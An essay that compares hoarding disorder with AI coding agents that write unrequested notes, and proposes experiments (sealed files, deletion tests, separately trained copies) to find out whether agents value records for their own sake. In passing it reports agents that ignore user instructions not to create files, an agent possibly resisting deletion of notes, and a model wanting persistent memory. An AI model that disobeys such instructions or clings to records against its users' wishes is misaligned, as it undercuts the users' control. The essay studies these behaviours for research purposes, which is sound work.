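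Later results on actual memory were less clear. Moshier, Wootton and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between self-reported and objective neuropsychological impairments*, compared 20 people with hoarding disorder to 33 people with OCD, some of whom also hoarded. The hoarding group reported more trouble with memory and attention, but the groups did about equally well on the tests. This suggests that people's distrust of their memories can exceed any measurable problem. It doesn't show that memory in hoarding disorder is normal, because the study was small and had no healthy comparison group. *Subjective cognitive complaints and objective cognitive impairment in hoarding disorder* (2021) adds that people with the disorder often use complaints about memory and attention to justify saving things.

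Kyrios, Mogan and colleagues, in *The cognitive-behavioral model of Hoarding Disorder*, examined more of the model at once. They gave questionnaires to 49 people who hoarded, 40 with OCD or an anxiety disorder, and 20 with no psychiatric history. Across all 109, the answers correlated with the severity of hoarding as follows:

| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|
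| Emotional attachment to possessions | 0.76 |
| Concern about losing the information or memories in possessions | 0.69 |
| Need to keep possessions in view | 0.63 |
| Belief that forgetting has serious consequences | 0.45 |
| Lack of confidence in memory and thinking | 0.44 |

When the researchers used all their measures together to predict severity, beliefs about saving possessions, fear of making decisions and few memories of a warm family improved the prediction, but confidence in memory and fear of forgetting did not. Memory may still matter, because the questionnaire on saving beliefs includes concerns about memory. The participants answered everything at one time, so the results can't show whether distrust of memory leads to hoarding or hoarding makes people distrust their memories.

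An experiment that changes people's confidence can distinguish between these possibilities. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes one by Cuttler and colleagues, in which people whose confidence in their memory had dropped felt more doubt and stronger urges to check what they had done. This is some evidence that distrust of memory can cause excessive precautions, though it concerns checking rather than hoarding.

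The agent in the running example has better reasons for its precautions, because its context will disappear and its notes do help. In this respect it is more like a person with amnesia who keeps a diary. It would be more like a person who hoards if it overestimated the risk, for example because an instruction to assume interruption led it to prepare for resets that never came. Even then, it would be keeping records for their expected use, and accurate information about resets should be enough to make it stop.

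### Files that nobody opens

Van Bennekom and colleagues described a 47-year-old man who took up to 1,000 digital photographs a day, mostly of landscapes. He kept them on four external hard drives, with backups on four more, and never looked at them again. Many were nearly identical, but he found them hard to delete because they brought back memories. He spent three to five hours a day organising them, which cut into his sleep. The researchers proposed digital hoarding as a new subtype of hoarding disorder, in which disorganised files take the place of clutter in the home.

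The man also hoarded paperwork and bicycle parts, and doctors had diagnosed him with autism, so his case can't show how digital hoarding develops in other people. It also isn't a clear case of wanting files for their own sake, because he was convinced that the pictures would be useful. He planned to merge some when new technology allowed it and to publish others. Under the definition of intrinsic valuing used here, a person who keeps a useless file because he expects to need it values it instrumentally and is mistaken about its usefulness.

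Researchers have since studied digital hoarding in people without a diagnosis. Neave and colleagues developed questionnaires about digital hoarding and the handling of files at work, according to *Exploration of factors of digital photo hoarding behavior among university students*. In Northumbria University's *Digital hoarders* (2021), Neave divides digital hoarders into four types, so a single motive probably doesn't explain them all. *Hoarding knowledge or hoarding stress?* cites estimates that 3.7% to 6% of the general population and 21.5% of younger people hoard files to a pathological degree. These figures depend heavily on the questionnaire's cutoff, since digital hoarding has no agreed diagnosis. *Why Do “Digital Hamsters” Hoard but Never Consume?* describes it as a widespread behaviour that researchers generally don't regard as a clinical disorder.

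People keep files they never open for several reasons. *Are all digital hoarding behavior alike?* lists overestimating their future value, emotional attachment, and anxiety about deleting them. Researchers at the University of Southern Queensland (2022) also mention ample storage and poor search tools, and some of their participants had collected more than 40 terabytes. Deleting a folder feels risky when it's hard to find out what it contains.

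Keeping files can also be less work than sorting them. Suppose someone has 1,000 holiday photographs and needs five seconds to decide whether to delete each one. Sorting them takes about 83 minutes, while keeping them all takes no time and costs almost nothing. The owner could therefore keep all of them for years, even if most were worthless to them.

An agent that finishes a task with a dozen files in its folder is in a similar position. Deleting them takes extra steps, and if the final reward depends only on the repair, training gives the agent no reason to do so. Surplus notes left by a coding agent may therefore show only that it wasn't rewarded for deleting them.

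### Does past usefulness explain hoarding?

Kyrios and colleagues report that almost a third of the people who hoarded in one earlier study had experienced material deprivation, as had about the same share of the comparison group. Several other studies found no notable link between deprivation and the severity of hoarding. If hoarding usually began in hard times, as Allport supposed of his miser's thrift, people who hoard should have experienced deprivation more often than others. These findings are the most direct evidence against explaining hoarding by past usefulness, though a person could also learn to value possessions without ever being poor.

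Twin studies suggest that genes also contribute to hoarding. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people, so a greater resemblance between identical twins points to a genetic influence. *Heritability of hoarding symptoms across adolescence and young adulthood* (Ivanov, Nordsletten and colleagues, 2017) used a short questionnaire to measure symptoms in thousands of Swedish twins. At age 15, scores correlated at 0.37 for identical twins and 0.17 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a rough heritability of 40%, and the study's full model attributed about 41% of the variation in symptoms to genetic differences. The figure was 31% at age 18 and 29% between 20 and 28.

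Strom, Smit and colleagues (2022) estimated that hoarding symptoms were 26% to 48% heritable in several groups of twins, but could not identify any specific genetic variant (*Meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies of hoarding symptoms in 27,651 individuals*). Their data included some of the same Swedish groups, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Heritability doesn't rule out reinforcement. Genes might affect how pleasant people find owning things, or how quickly they learn from that pleasure. A person's own experience with useful possessions could account for part of the variation that genes don't explain. Growing up in the same home made almost no difference, except among 15-year-old girls, but siblings can have different experiences.

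Ivanov and colleagues' repeated measurements are more informative. Symptoms at 15 and 18 correlated at 0.40, and genetic influences explained about 65% of that stability. Experiences that twins did not share mostly affected symptoms at only one of the two ages. If useful possessions had gradually built up a lasting attachment, their influence should have carried over from 15 to 18. This isn't conclusive, because the method counts measurement error as part of unshared experience, and measurement error also varies from one age to the next.

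### Animals that store food

Some animals have an evolved tendency to store food. *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids* (Daw, Beheim and Wascher, 2025) reports that food storing has evolved repeatedly in vertebrates and invertebrates because it helps animals through periods when food is scarce. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* describes how black-capped chickadees hide more food as the days get shorter. Day length can trigger this increase whether or not the bird benefited from the last seed it hid.

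This weakens the case for learned reinforcement as the origin of hoarding, but I think it offers a fairly good comparison for an agent after release. Evolution favoured birds that stored food because storing kept them alive, and their descendants inherited a tendency to store food when a signal from the environment triggers it. Similarly, training could favour memory writes because they help with tasks, and produce an agent that writes to memory whenever it sees an unfamiliar program, even though its weights are now fixed. In both cases, the behaviour was useful during selection and can occur later without any new reward.

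At most, the comparison suggests that record-keeping could become a habit. Birds eat much of what they store, and nothing here suggests that they value a store of food for its own sake. It is also unclear how much food storing has to do with people hoarding newspapers. *Glutamatergic neurons and GABAergic neurons of medial prefrontal cortex control hoarding-like behavior* reports that fasting produced hoarding-like behaviour in mice and describes this as analogous to excessive hoarding in people, but a hungry mouse has an obvious use for food.

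### Attachment and relief

Kyrios and colleagues found that emotional attachment had the strongest correlation with hoarding severity. They suggest that possessions may give people a sense of security that they lacked as children. People who remembered less warmth in their families tended to hoard more, with a correlation of −0.49, but people with psychological problems may remember their childhoods more negatively.

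Sentimental attachment to an object need not begin with its usefulness. People keep a concert ticket stub because it reminds them of the evening, not because the ticket got them in. A language model may have learned from human text to describe old records with the same affection, so such descriptions would not show that rewards for using the records had made the model attached to them.

Current explanations of hoarding include reinforcement, but the reward usually isn't the object's usefulness. *Level of Insight in Patients With Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* describes a model in which the pleasure of acquiring or keeping things reinforces hoarding, as does avoiding the discomfort of discarding them. Suppose a woman feels anxious at the thought of throwing away an old magazine, so she keeps it. Her anxiety fades at once, which rewards her for keeping the magazine even if she has never read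 it.

A brain-imaging study gives this account some support. According to Chatelaine, 43 people with hoarding disorder, 31 with OCD and 33 with neither brought their own junk mail and newspapers and decided whether to shred them. Brain activity during these decisions was stronger in the hoarding group, including in areas that regulate emotion. This doesn't show what caused the attachment, but junk mail is a good test because it was probably never much use.

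Hoarding is therefore weak evidence that something useful as a means can come to be valued for its own sake. The chimpanzees that worked for poker chips are a better comparison for a trained agent, because they came to value the chips by exchanging them for grapes.

### Where hoarders and agents are alike

Some of the likenesses between hoarding and surplus record-keeping come from a shared mechanism, while others are only similar on the surface.

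| | Person who hoards | Agent that writes records | Kind of likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Pleasure at acquiring and keeping, relief at not discarding | Success at tasks that the records help with | Appearance |
| Cost of storage | Living space for objects, almost nothing for files | A step for each write, then often nothing | Mechanism, for files |
| Distress at deletion | A common reason for keeping things | No demonstrated counterpart | Appearance |
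| Retrieval | Clutter hides what the person needs | Surplus entries crowd out useful ones | Mechanism |
| Response to correction | Never discarding prevents the person from learning that it is safe | Always writing prevents training from comparing it with not writing | Mechanism, in part |

Cheap storage removes one reason to delete files, for both people and agents. This can explain why files pile up, but not why anyone started keeping them. Developers can give an agent a reason to delete by penalizing the size of its memory, as in Memory-R2, while a person with a nearly free cloud account faces no such penalty.

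Apparent distress could be the most misleading similarity between an agent and a person who hoards. When a clean-up command would delete notes.md, an agent might write that it "can't bear to lose" the file. It could have learned the phrase from people, and it would have good reason to protect a file it needs for the repair. A person with hoarding disorder may feel distress at losing an object even when the loss affects nothing else. To find a counterpart in an agent, researchers would have to show that some internal state both responds to the loss of a useless record and makes the agent try to prevent it.

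Poor retrieval affects the person and the agent similarly because both can look through only a limited number of things. Frost describes people who fail to pay bills because the bills get lost in the clutter, and near-copies can bury the one useful entry in an agent's memory bank. But a person may respond by leaving important things in view, which adds to the clutter, while an agent that trains on such failures loses reward for them.

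Kyrios and colleagues explain that people who avoid discarding things miss the experiences that could correct their beliefs. Someone who has never thrown out a newspaper, for example, has never found out that he can manage without it. GRPO similarly gets no evidence about skipping notes.md from a group in which all 16 rollouts write it. If the agent writes the file with probability 0.95, this happens in 44% of groups (0.95¹⁶), and at 0.99 it happens in 85%. However, the person avoids discarding things because it is unpleasant, while for the agent, skipping the file has merely become improbable.

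The remedies are also similar. A therapist can ask a patient to discard something and see what happens, and a developer can remove the notes from some rollouts. But the patient is probably harder to change. Van Bennekom and colleagues' patient progressed slowly because he wanted full control over his treatment. Recognising the problem isn't enough either, since 50 of the 60 patients whose insight was recorded in *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* had good insight and still met the criteria. A developer can change an agent's weights without its cooperation, and a penalty nearly eliminated needless web searches in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has yet shown that a penalty works as well on surplus notes, but the difficulty of treating people who hoard is no reason to expect that it won't.

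## How to tell whether an agent values its records, and what has been observed

Coding agents already write notes that nobody asked for. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this in detail. Cognition reworked Devin, its coding agent, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently from earlier models.

### Notes that nobody asked for

Without prompting, Sonnet 4.5 used the file system as its memory, often writing summaries and notes to files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md for the user and for its own later reference. It did this more as it neared the end of its context window, and it wrote more summary text when the window was shorter. It sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

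Cognition hoped these notes could replace part of Devin's own memory system, but performance fell when Cognition relied on the notes alone. The model sometimes left out important details when it paraphrased its task, and it couldn't predict which information it would need later.

The timing of the notes suggests that the model was sensitive to their usefulness. An agent that writes for later use has the most reason to write when a reset is near. However, a habit could produce the same timing. If resets in training always came when the context was nearly full, a nearly full context could trigger the writing even when no reset was coming.

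Sonnet 4.5 also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out. Cognition prevented this by enabling a one-million-token window but capping actual use at 200,000, so that the model believed it had plenty of room. Cognition doesn't report whether this also reduced the number of notes, which would have been more informative here.

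Putting more effort into the summary than into the problem looks like habit, since an agent that writes for later use should stop once it has recorded what it needs. The gaps in the notes are harder to interpret. The model may have ignored what the notes were for, or it may have written them for later use but done it badly. Cognition thinks reinforcement learning had not yet made the behaviour reliable, which fits poor skill better than indifference.

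None of this shows that the model valued records intrinsically. The user or the model itself might have read the notes, and Cognition describes no case in which the model wrote a note after working out that nobody would read it. The account is also informal and contains no counts.

### Surplus files in other products and newer models

Users of other products have complained about similar files. In *Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 is creating a lot of unnecessary .md*, Rubanskyi (2025) described an agent in Atlassian's coding tool that sometimes created two or three new files of more than 60 lines each after changing about 20 lines of code. Rubanskyi hadn't asked for the files and suspected that the product's built-in instructions were the cause. In *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported getting summary files after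 very small changes and had not noticed them with other models. This suggests that the model is the cause, although an editor can send different instructions to different models.

In *Why is Claude 4 on Cursor suddenly creating new files for EVERYTHING*, another Cursor user reports repeatedly telling the older Claude 4 to stop creating files, without success. Creating files despite instructions not to is more interesting than just creating too many, but the files this user described were mostly Python programs for doing the requested job rather than notes.

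Anthropic now lists Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated. Its current guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and still includes an instruction for agents that leave too many files behind. Anthropic says its latest models sometimes use files, especially Python scripts, as a "temporary scratchpad", and that this can improve their coding. It also says Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files.

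Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that the reports and summaries this model saves are often longer than those of earlier models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* mentions unrequested backup copies of code. In very long sessions, Fable 5 also occasionally offers to summarise its work and hand over to a new session, mostly when the surrounding program shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens. Telling the model that it has plenty left helps reduce these offers. As with Sonnet 4.5, the behaviour depends on how many tokens the model believes it has left.

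Anthropic doesn't report how often any of this happens, and it recommends short instructions as the remedy. If those instructions work as well as Anthropic suggests, that is evidence against a strong attachment to files. The attachment could still be weak, since an agent could want records and still give priority to a user's request.

Newer models also get more out of their notes. Anthropic reports that a persistent file memory improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. An agent that values notes only for their usefulness should write more as they become more useful, so an increase in note-taking from one model to the next would be poor evidence of an intrinsic drive.

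Researchers can also ask a model what it wants. According to *Model Welfare*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model expressed a wish for memory that users can control. The summary lists this wish beside the model's observation that users remember their conversations while it does not, so the wish may be more about its relationships with users than about records. The model could also have learned to express such a wish from human text, and an interview doesn't show what it would give up to have memory.

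### Whether agents use what they write

If agents valued writing notes for its own sake, many of the notes might go unread. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 occasions on which an agent read, searched, created or edited documentation. A quarter of these involved the agents' own working notes, such as plans and logs. The agents consulted working notes 382 times and wrote or edited them 367 times.

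These totals suggest that agents use the notes. They don't show that every note was read, since an agent could open one plan ten times and never open nine others. Agents may also have read some notes to prepare for another edit.

Gao and Chen classified 70.2% of all documentation activity as self-initiated and 20.4% as a response to a user's instruction. "Self-initiated" means that the agent acted on its own initiative or because of its current work, whether or not it had a further use for the document. Gao and Chen deliberately did not record purposes, because one can't tell from a log of tool calls why an agent opened or wrote a file.

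An agent can also write a useful note and later retrieve it without acting on it. In one set of difficult tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the correct information was among the retrieved memories in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

Other records are useful only in some settings. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested model-written files that describe a code project for later agents. The files increased costs without significantly improving accuracy, apparently because they repeated existing documentation. They helped when the researchers removed all other documentation. An agent that writes an unnecessary file may therefore be overestimating how much the next reader will need it.

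To find out why an agent keeps notes, researchers would have to change what the notes can achieve and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### The devaluation test in rats and people

Psychologists have used this approach with animals since 1981, when Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then paired eating the pellets with illness, which made the pellets less attractive, and gave the rats the lever again. A rat that presses to get pellets should now press less, while one that presses out of habit should continue, because the lever and the test box still trigger the action.

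de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain why the lever delivers no pellets during such a test. If it did, the rat could learn afresh that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and a habit would start to weaken. Without pellets, the rat can reduce its pressing only by combining two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants them. After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food. After extensive training, they continue.

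Showing the same effect in people has been difficult. In one of de Wit and colleagues' experiments, students pressed a pedal to avoid mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. A student acting from habit would still press the pedal for the disconnected wrist. The longer training did not make this more common. Four other experiments, one with a loud noise and three with rewards, also failed to produce stronger habits.

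Some later experiments succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework* used a mobile game and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players, who had trained more, were more likely to stay flexible. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses in about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude roughly 30% to 50% of participants.

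The fact that an agent wrote notes in thousands of training rollouts therefore doesn't show that it writes from habit. De Wit and colleagues also point out that a person can fail the test because they have weak control over their actions, without having an unusually strong habit. Similarly, an agent that keeps writing useless notes might be bad at applying what it has just read about them.

### Making a record useless without destroying it

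A rat presses a lever to get a food pellet, which it wants for its own sake. When an agent writes to memory, it produces a file that helps it with a repair. To test whether the agent values the file itself, researchers have to make the file useless for the repair while leaving it intact.

Suppose the agent in the running example finds the cause of the bug at step 20, as usual. Before the job starts, the program tells it what will happen to notes.md:

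- **Returned:** the agent gets the file back after the reset.
- **Sealed:** the file goes into a permanent store that neither the agent nor anyone else can ever open.
- **Erased:** the program deletes the file at the reset.

An agent with purely instrumental reasons should write the file only when it will get the file back. An agent that writes out of habit should write it in all three conditions. An agent that wants records to exist should write the sealed file, but it has little reason to write one that will soon be erased, unless it can save a copy elsewhere. Someone comparing only "returned" with "erased" could mistake this last agent for a purely instrumental one, because it might also stop writing in the erased condition.

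The agent has to believe the statement. The program could let it save a practice file, try to open it and receive an error, which corresponds to letting the rat taste the pellet after its illness. Because the model can still learn from its context during the test, each attempt should start with a fresh context, and saving a file should return the same message in every condition.

### Cost, deletion and a full context

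Saving a sealed file is weak evidence that an agent values its records if saving has no downside, because an agent that values records only for their usefulness has no reason to avoid saving it either. The test is stronger if writing reduces the agent's chance of success, for example by using up steps on a task with a tight step limit. This works better than telling the agent that writing will lower its score, because the agent might not care about its score when no training follows.

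Suppose writing the file lowers the chance of a successful repair by 2, 10 or 30 percentage points. If the agent will get the file back, having it raises success by 30 points, so writing it is worthwhile when the loss is 2 or 10. If the file is sealed, the agent gets no such benefit, and writing it isn't worthwhile at any of these losses. An agent that wants records might still write a sealed file when the loss is 2 points but not when it is 30. The largest loss it accepts would measure how much it values the file compared with the repair.

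A deletion test would check whether an agent values its existing records. Suppose a folder contains 30 outdated notes about clock.py and one correct note, and the program shows the agent five notes chosen by similarity. Deleting the outdated notes makes the correct one much more likely to appear. Once it understands this, an agent that only wants to finish the repair should delete them, but one that values the records themselves might refuse, or copy them to another folder first, even though copying uses up steps it needs for the repair.

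Researchers would have to make the benefit of deleting records very clear, because keeping them is often sensible. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) let agents retain, delete or consolidate their records of past episodes. The agents kept the records by default and did better than agents that had to consolidate them. But in *When Does Memory Help?*, out-of-date entries significantly harmed one of the memory systems, so deletion can help too.

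In the remaining test, researchers give the agent a context large enough for the whole job and tell it that no reset will come. Everything it has found stays in view, so notes.md adds nothing. The researchers should vary the token countdown separately from the announcement about the reset. If the countdown shows that space is nearly gone but only one step remains, the agent has no use for a note. An agent that writes one anyway may be responding to the countdown out of habit. Cognition's million-token trick shows that developers can change how much context a model believes it has left without changing the actual amount.

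| Test | Instrumental record-keeping | Habit | Intrinsic valuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever read the file, but it will survive | Stops writing if writing has any cost | Writes about as often as before | Writes, and may check that the file is safe |
| Writing lowers the chance of success | Writes only if the note helps more than it costs | Changes little as the cost rises | Accepts some loss for a useless record, up to a limit |
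| Deleting records improves the result | Deletes them | Deletes them, unless it has also formed a habit of keeping files | Resists deleting, or saves copies first |
| The context holds everything and no reset will come | Writes few or no notes | Writes when the usual triggers are present | Writes so that a lasting record exists |

These predictions are for pure cases. A real agent could have both a mild habit of keeping records and a good instrumental reason to keep them. It could also write a note by accident, just as the model sometimes picked up a useless key. The pattern across the tests is therefore better evidence than any single note.

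### Separating a habit from a want

Habit and intrinsic valuing both predict that the agent will keep writing sealed files, so further tests have to separate them. The program could automatically save an identical permanent record and tell the agent that it has done so. An agent that wants the record to exist can then return to the repair, while an agent with a habit of writing notes.md should still write the file. This test would not work for an agent that wants ever more records, but such an agent should also write extra sealed files when it already has one, and researchers can count those.

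Another option is to make the notes folder read-only, as in the earlier example, and see whether the agent looks for another way to make a record. The file must again be sealed, and writing to it must again put the agent at a disadvantage, since an agent that needs its notes for the repair would also look for another way.

Researchers should also test whether the agent keeps taking other learned actions after they stop being useful. They could train it to run a code-formatting check that sometimes helps, then tell it that the check's results no longer matter. If it keeps running the check as often as it keeps writing sealed notes, it probably has trouble adjusting learned actions in general. Only greater persistence with the notes would suggest that it values records.

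### Other reasons to write a note that looks useless

An agent told that nobody will read the file may not believe it. With the earlier figures, even a 10% chance that the instruction is wrong makes a note worth writing when writing it loses the agent only two percentage points. If the loss is raised to ten points, doubt justifies the note only when the agent puts that chance above one in three.

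De Wit and colleagues handled the same problem by asking participants afterwards how confident they had been, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the disconnected wrist was safe. Researchers could ask an agent a similar question after it has acted, in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question can't influence its behaviour. Its answer might not match the estimate that guided the action, so it's safer to combine the question with a high cost.

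A note may also be meant for the user. SUMMARY.md is a natural name for a report on finished work, and Cognition thought that Sonnet 4.5 wrote partly for the user. The test should therefore give the agent another way to report and tell it that the user can't see the folder. Anthropic describes a tool for sending messages directly to the user, but notes that Fable 5 rarely calls it unless the developer specifies when to use it, so providing such a tool might not stop the agent from putting its report in a file.

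Writing can help an agent think, even if nobody reads the file later. While composing notes.md, the agent may notice that the fault in clock.py also explains a second error, and it can use that insight until its context is reset. To exclude this benefit, researchers could let the agent write out its findings as ordinary reasoning, then offer it a command that copies the text into a sealed file. If the agent spends several steps copying the text, the benefit of composing it can't be the reason, because copying adds no new thought.

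In everyday observations, the most common problem is probably that the agent has been instructed to take notes. Anthropic's memory tool adds a request to record progress, and the company's prompting guide recommends progress files and includes a sample instruction to save state before the context runs out. A user who sees only their own request may think the agent's notes are spontaneous. Instructions can also differ between models. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of the built-in instructions in its coding product Claude Code for Opus 5 and Fable 5, so a difference in note-taking between old and new models in that product could come from the instructions.

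Every condition should use the same short instructions, with no request for documentation. Another condition could forbid notes, although an agent that obeys might still want them. The deletion test needs care because Anthropic offers developers a sample instruction for agents to ask before deleting files and not to discard unfamiliar ones. An agent following this instruction may look attached to files when it is being careful with someone else's property.

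### Training one model in three ways

Even if a model passed every test for intrinsic valuing, the cause would still be uncertain. Human text, or graders who liked records, might have taught the model to value them. To isolate the effect of credit assignment, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same tools and instructions, and vary only what happens to the notes.

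All three copies face a reset at step 100, and the program then pastes the contents of notes.md into the new context. For one copy it always pastes the agent's own notes, for another it always pastes a blank file, and for the third it chooses between them at random in each rollout. Only the final reward trains the model. With a 40% chance of writing at the start and a cost of two points, the average push towards writing follows from the earlier formula:

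| Training condition | Notes after the reset | Gain from writing | Initial push towards writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful memory | The agent's own | 0.28 | 0.24 × 0.28 = +0.067 |
| Randomly useful memory | The agent's own in half of rollouts | 0.13 | 0.24 × 0.13 = +0.031 |
| Useless memory | Always blank | −0.02 | 0.24 × −0.02 = −0.005 |

The copy with randomly useful memory can't predict whether a note will survive, so its best policy is to always write, even though half of its notes are wasted. Testing this copy would show whether learning to write despite frequent waste makes an agent slower to stop when it is told that a particular note is useless.

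After training, all three copies and the original model would take the same tests on unfamiliar tasks. The tests would include sealed files, saving that requires giving something up, and automatic saving. If all four save equally many sealed files, the tendency predates this training. If only the copy with useful memory writes often but stops when the file is sealed, it has learned to use notes instrumentally. If that copy gives something up to save sealed files, stops when the program saves a permanent record for it, and works around obstacles to saving when the program doesn't, the case for an intrinsic drive produced by credit assignment would be much stronger.

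Two differences between the copies could still distort the comparison. The copy with useful memory succeeds more often, so researchers should give the copy with useless memory easier repairs until their success rates match. The copy with useful memory also gets more practice at writing. To control for this, researchers could add a fourth copy that is instructed to write just as often but always gets a blank file back. If that copy later saves as many sealed files as the one with useful memory, practice or obedience explains the behaviour better than reward does.

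Each kind of training would have to run several times from different random starts, because a single run can favour writing by chance even when notes do nothing. Luo and colleagues' experiment already has some of the necessary parts, including optional files, a reward only for the task, and blanked files. It did not measure how often an agent still gives something up to write a file after learning that the file will never be opened.
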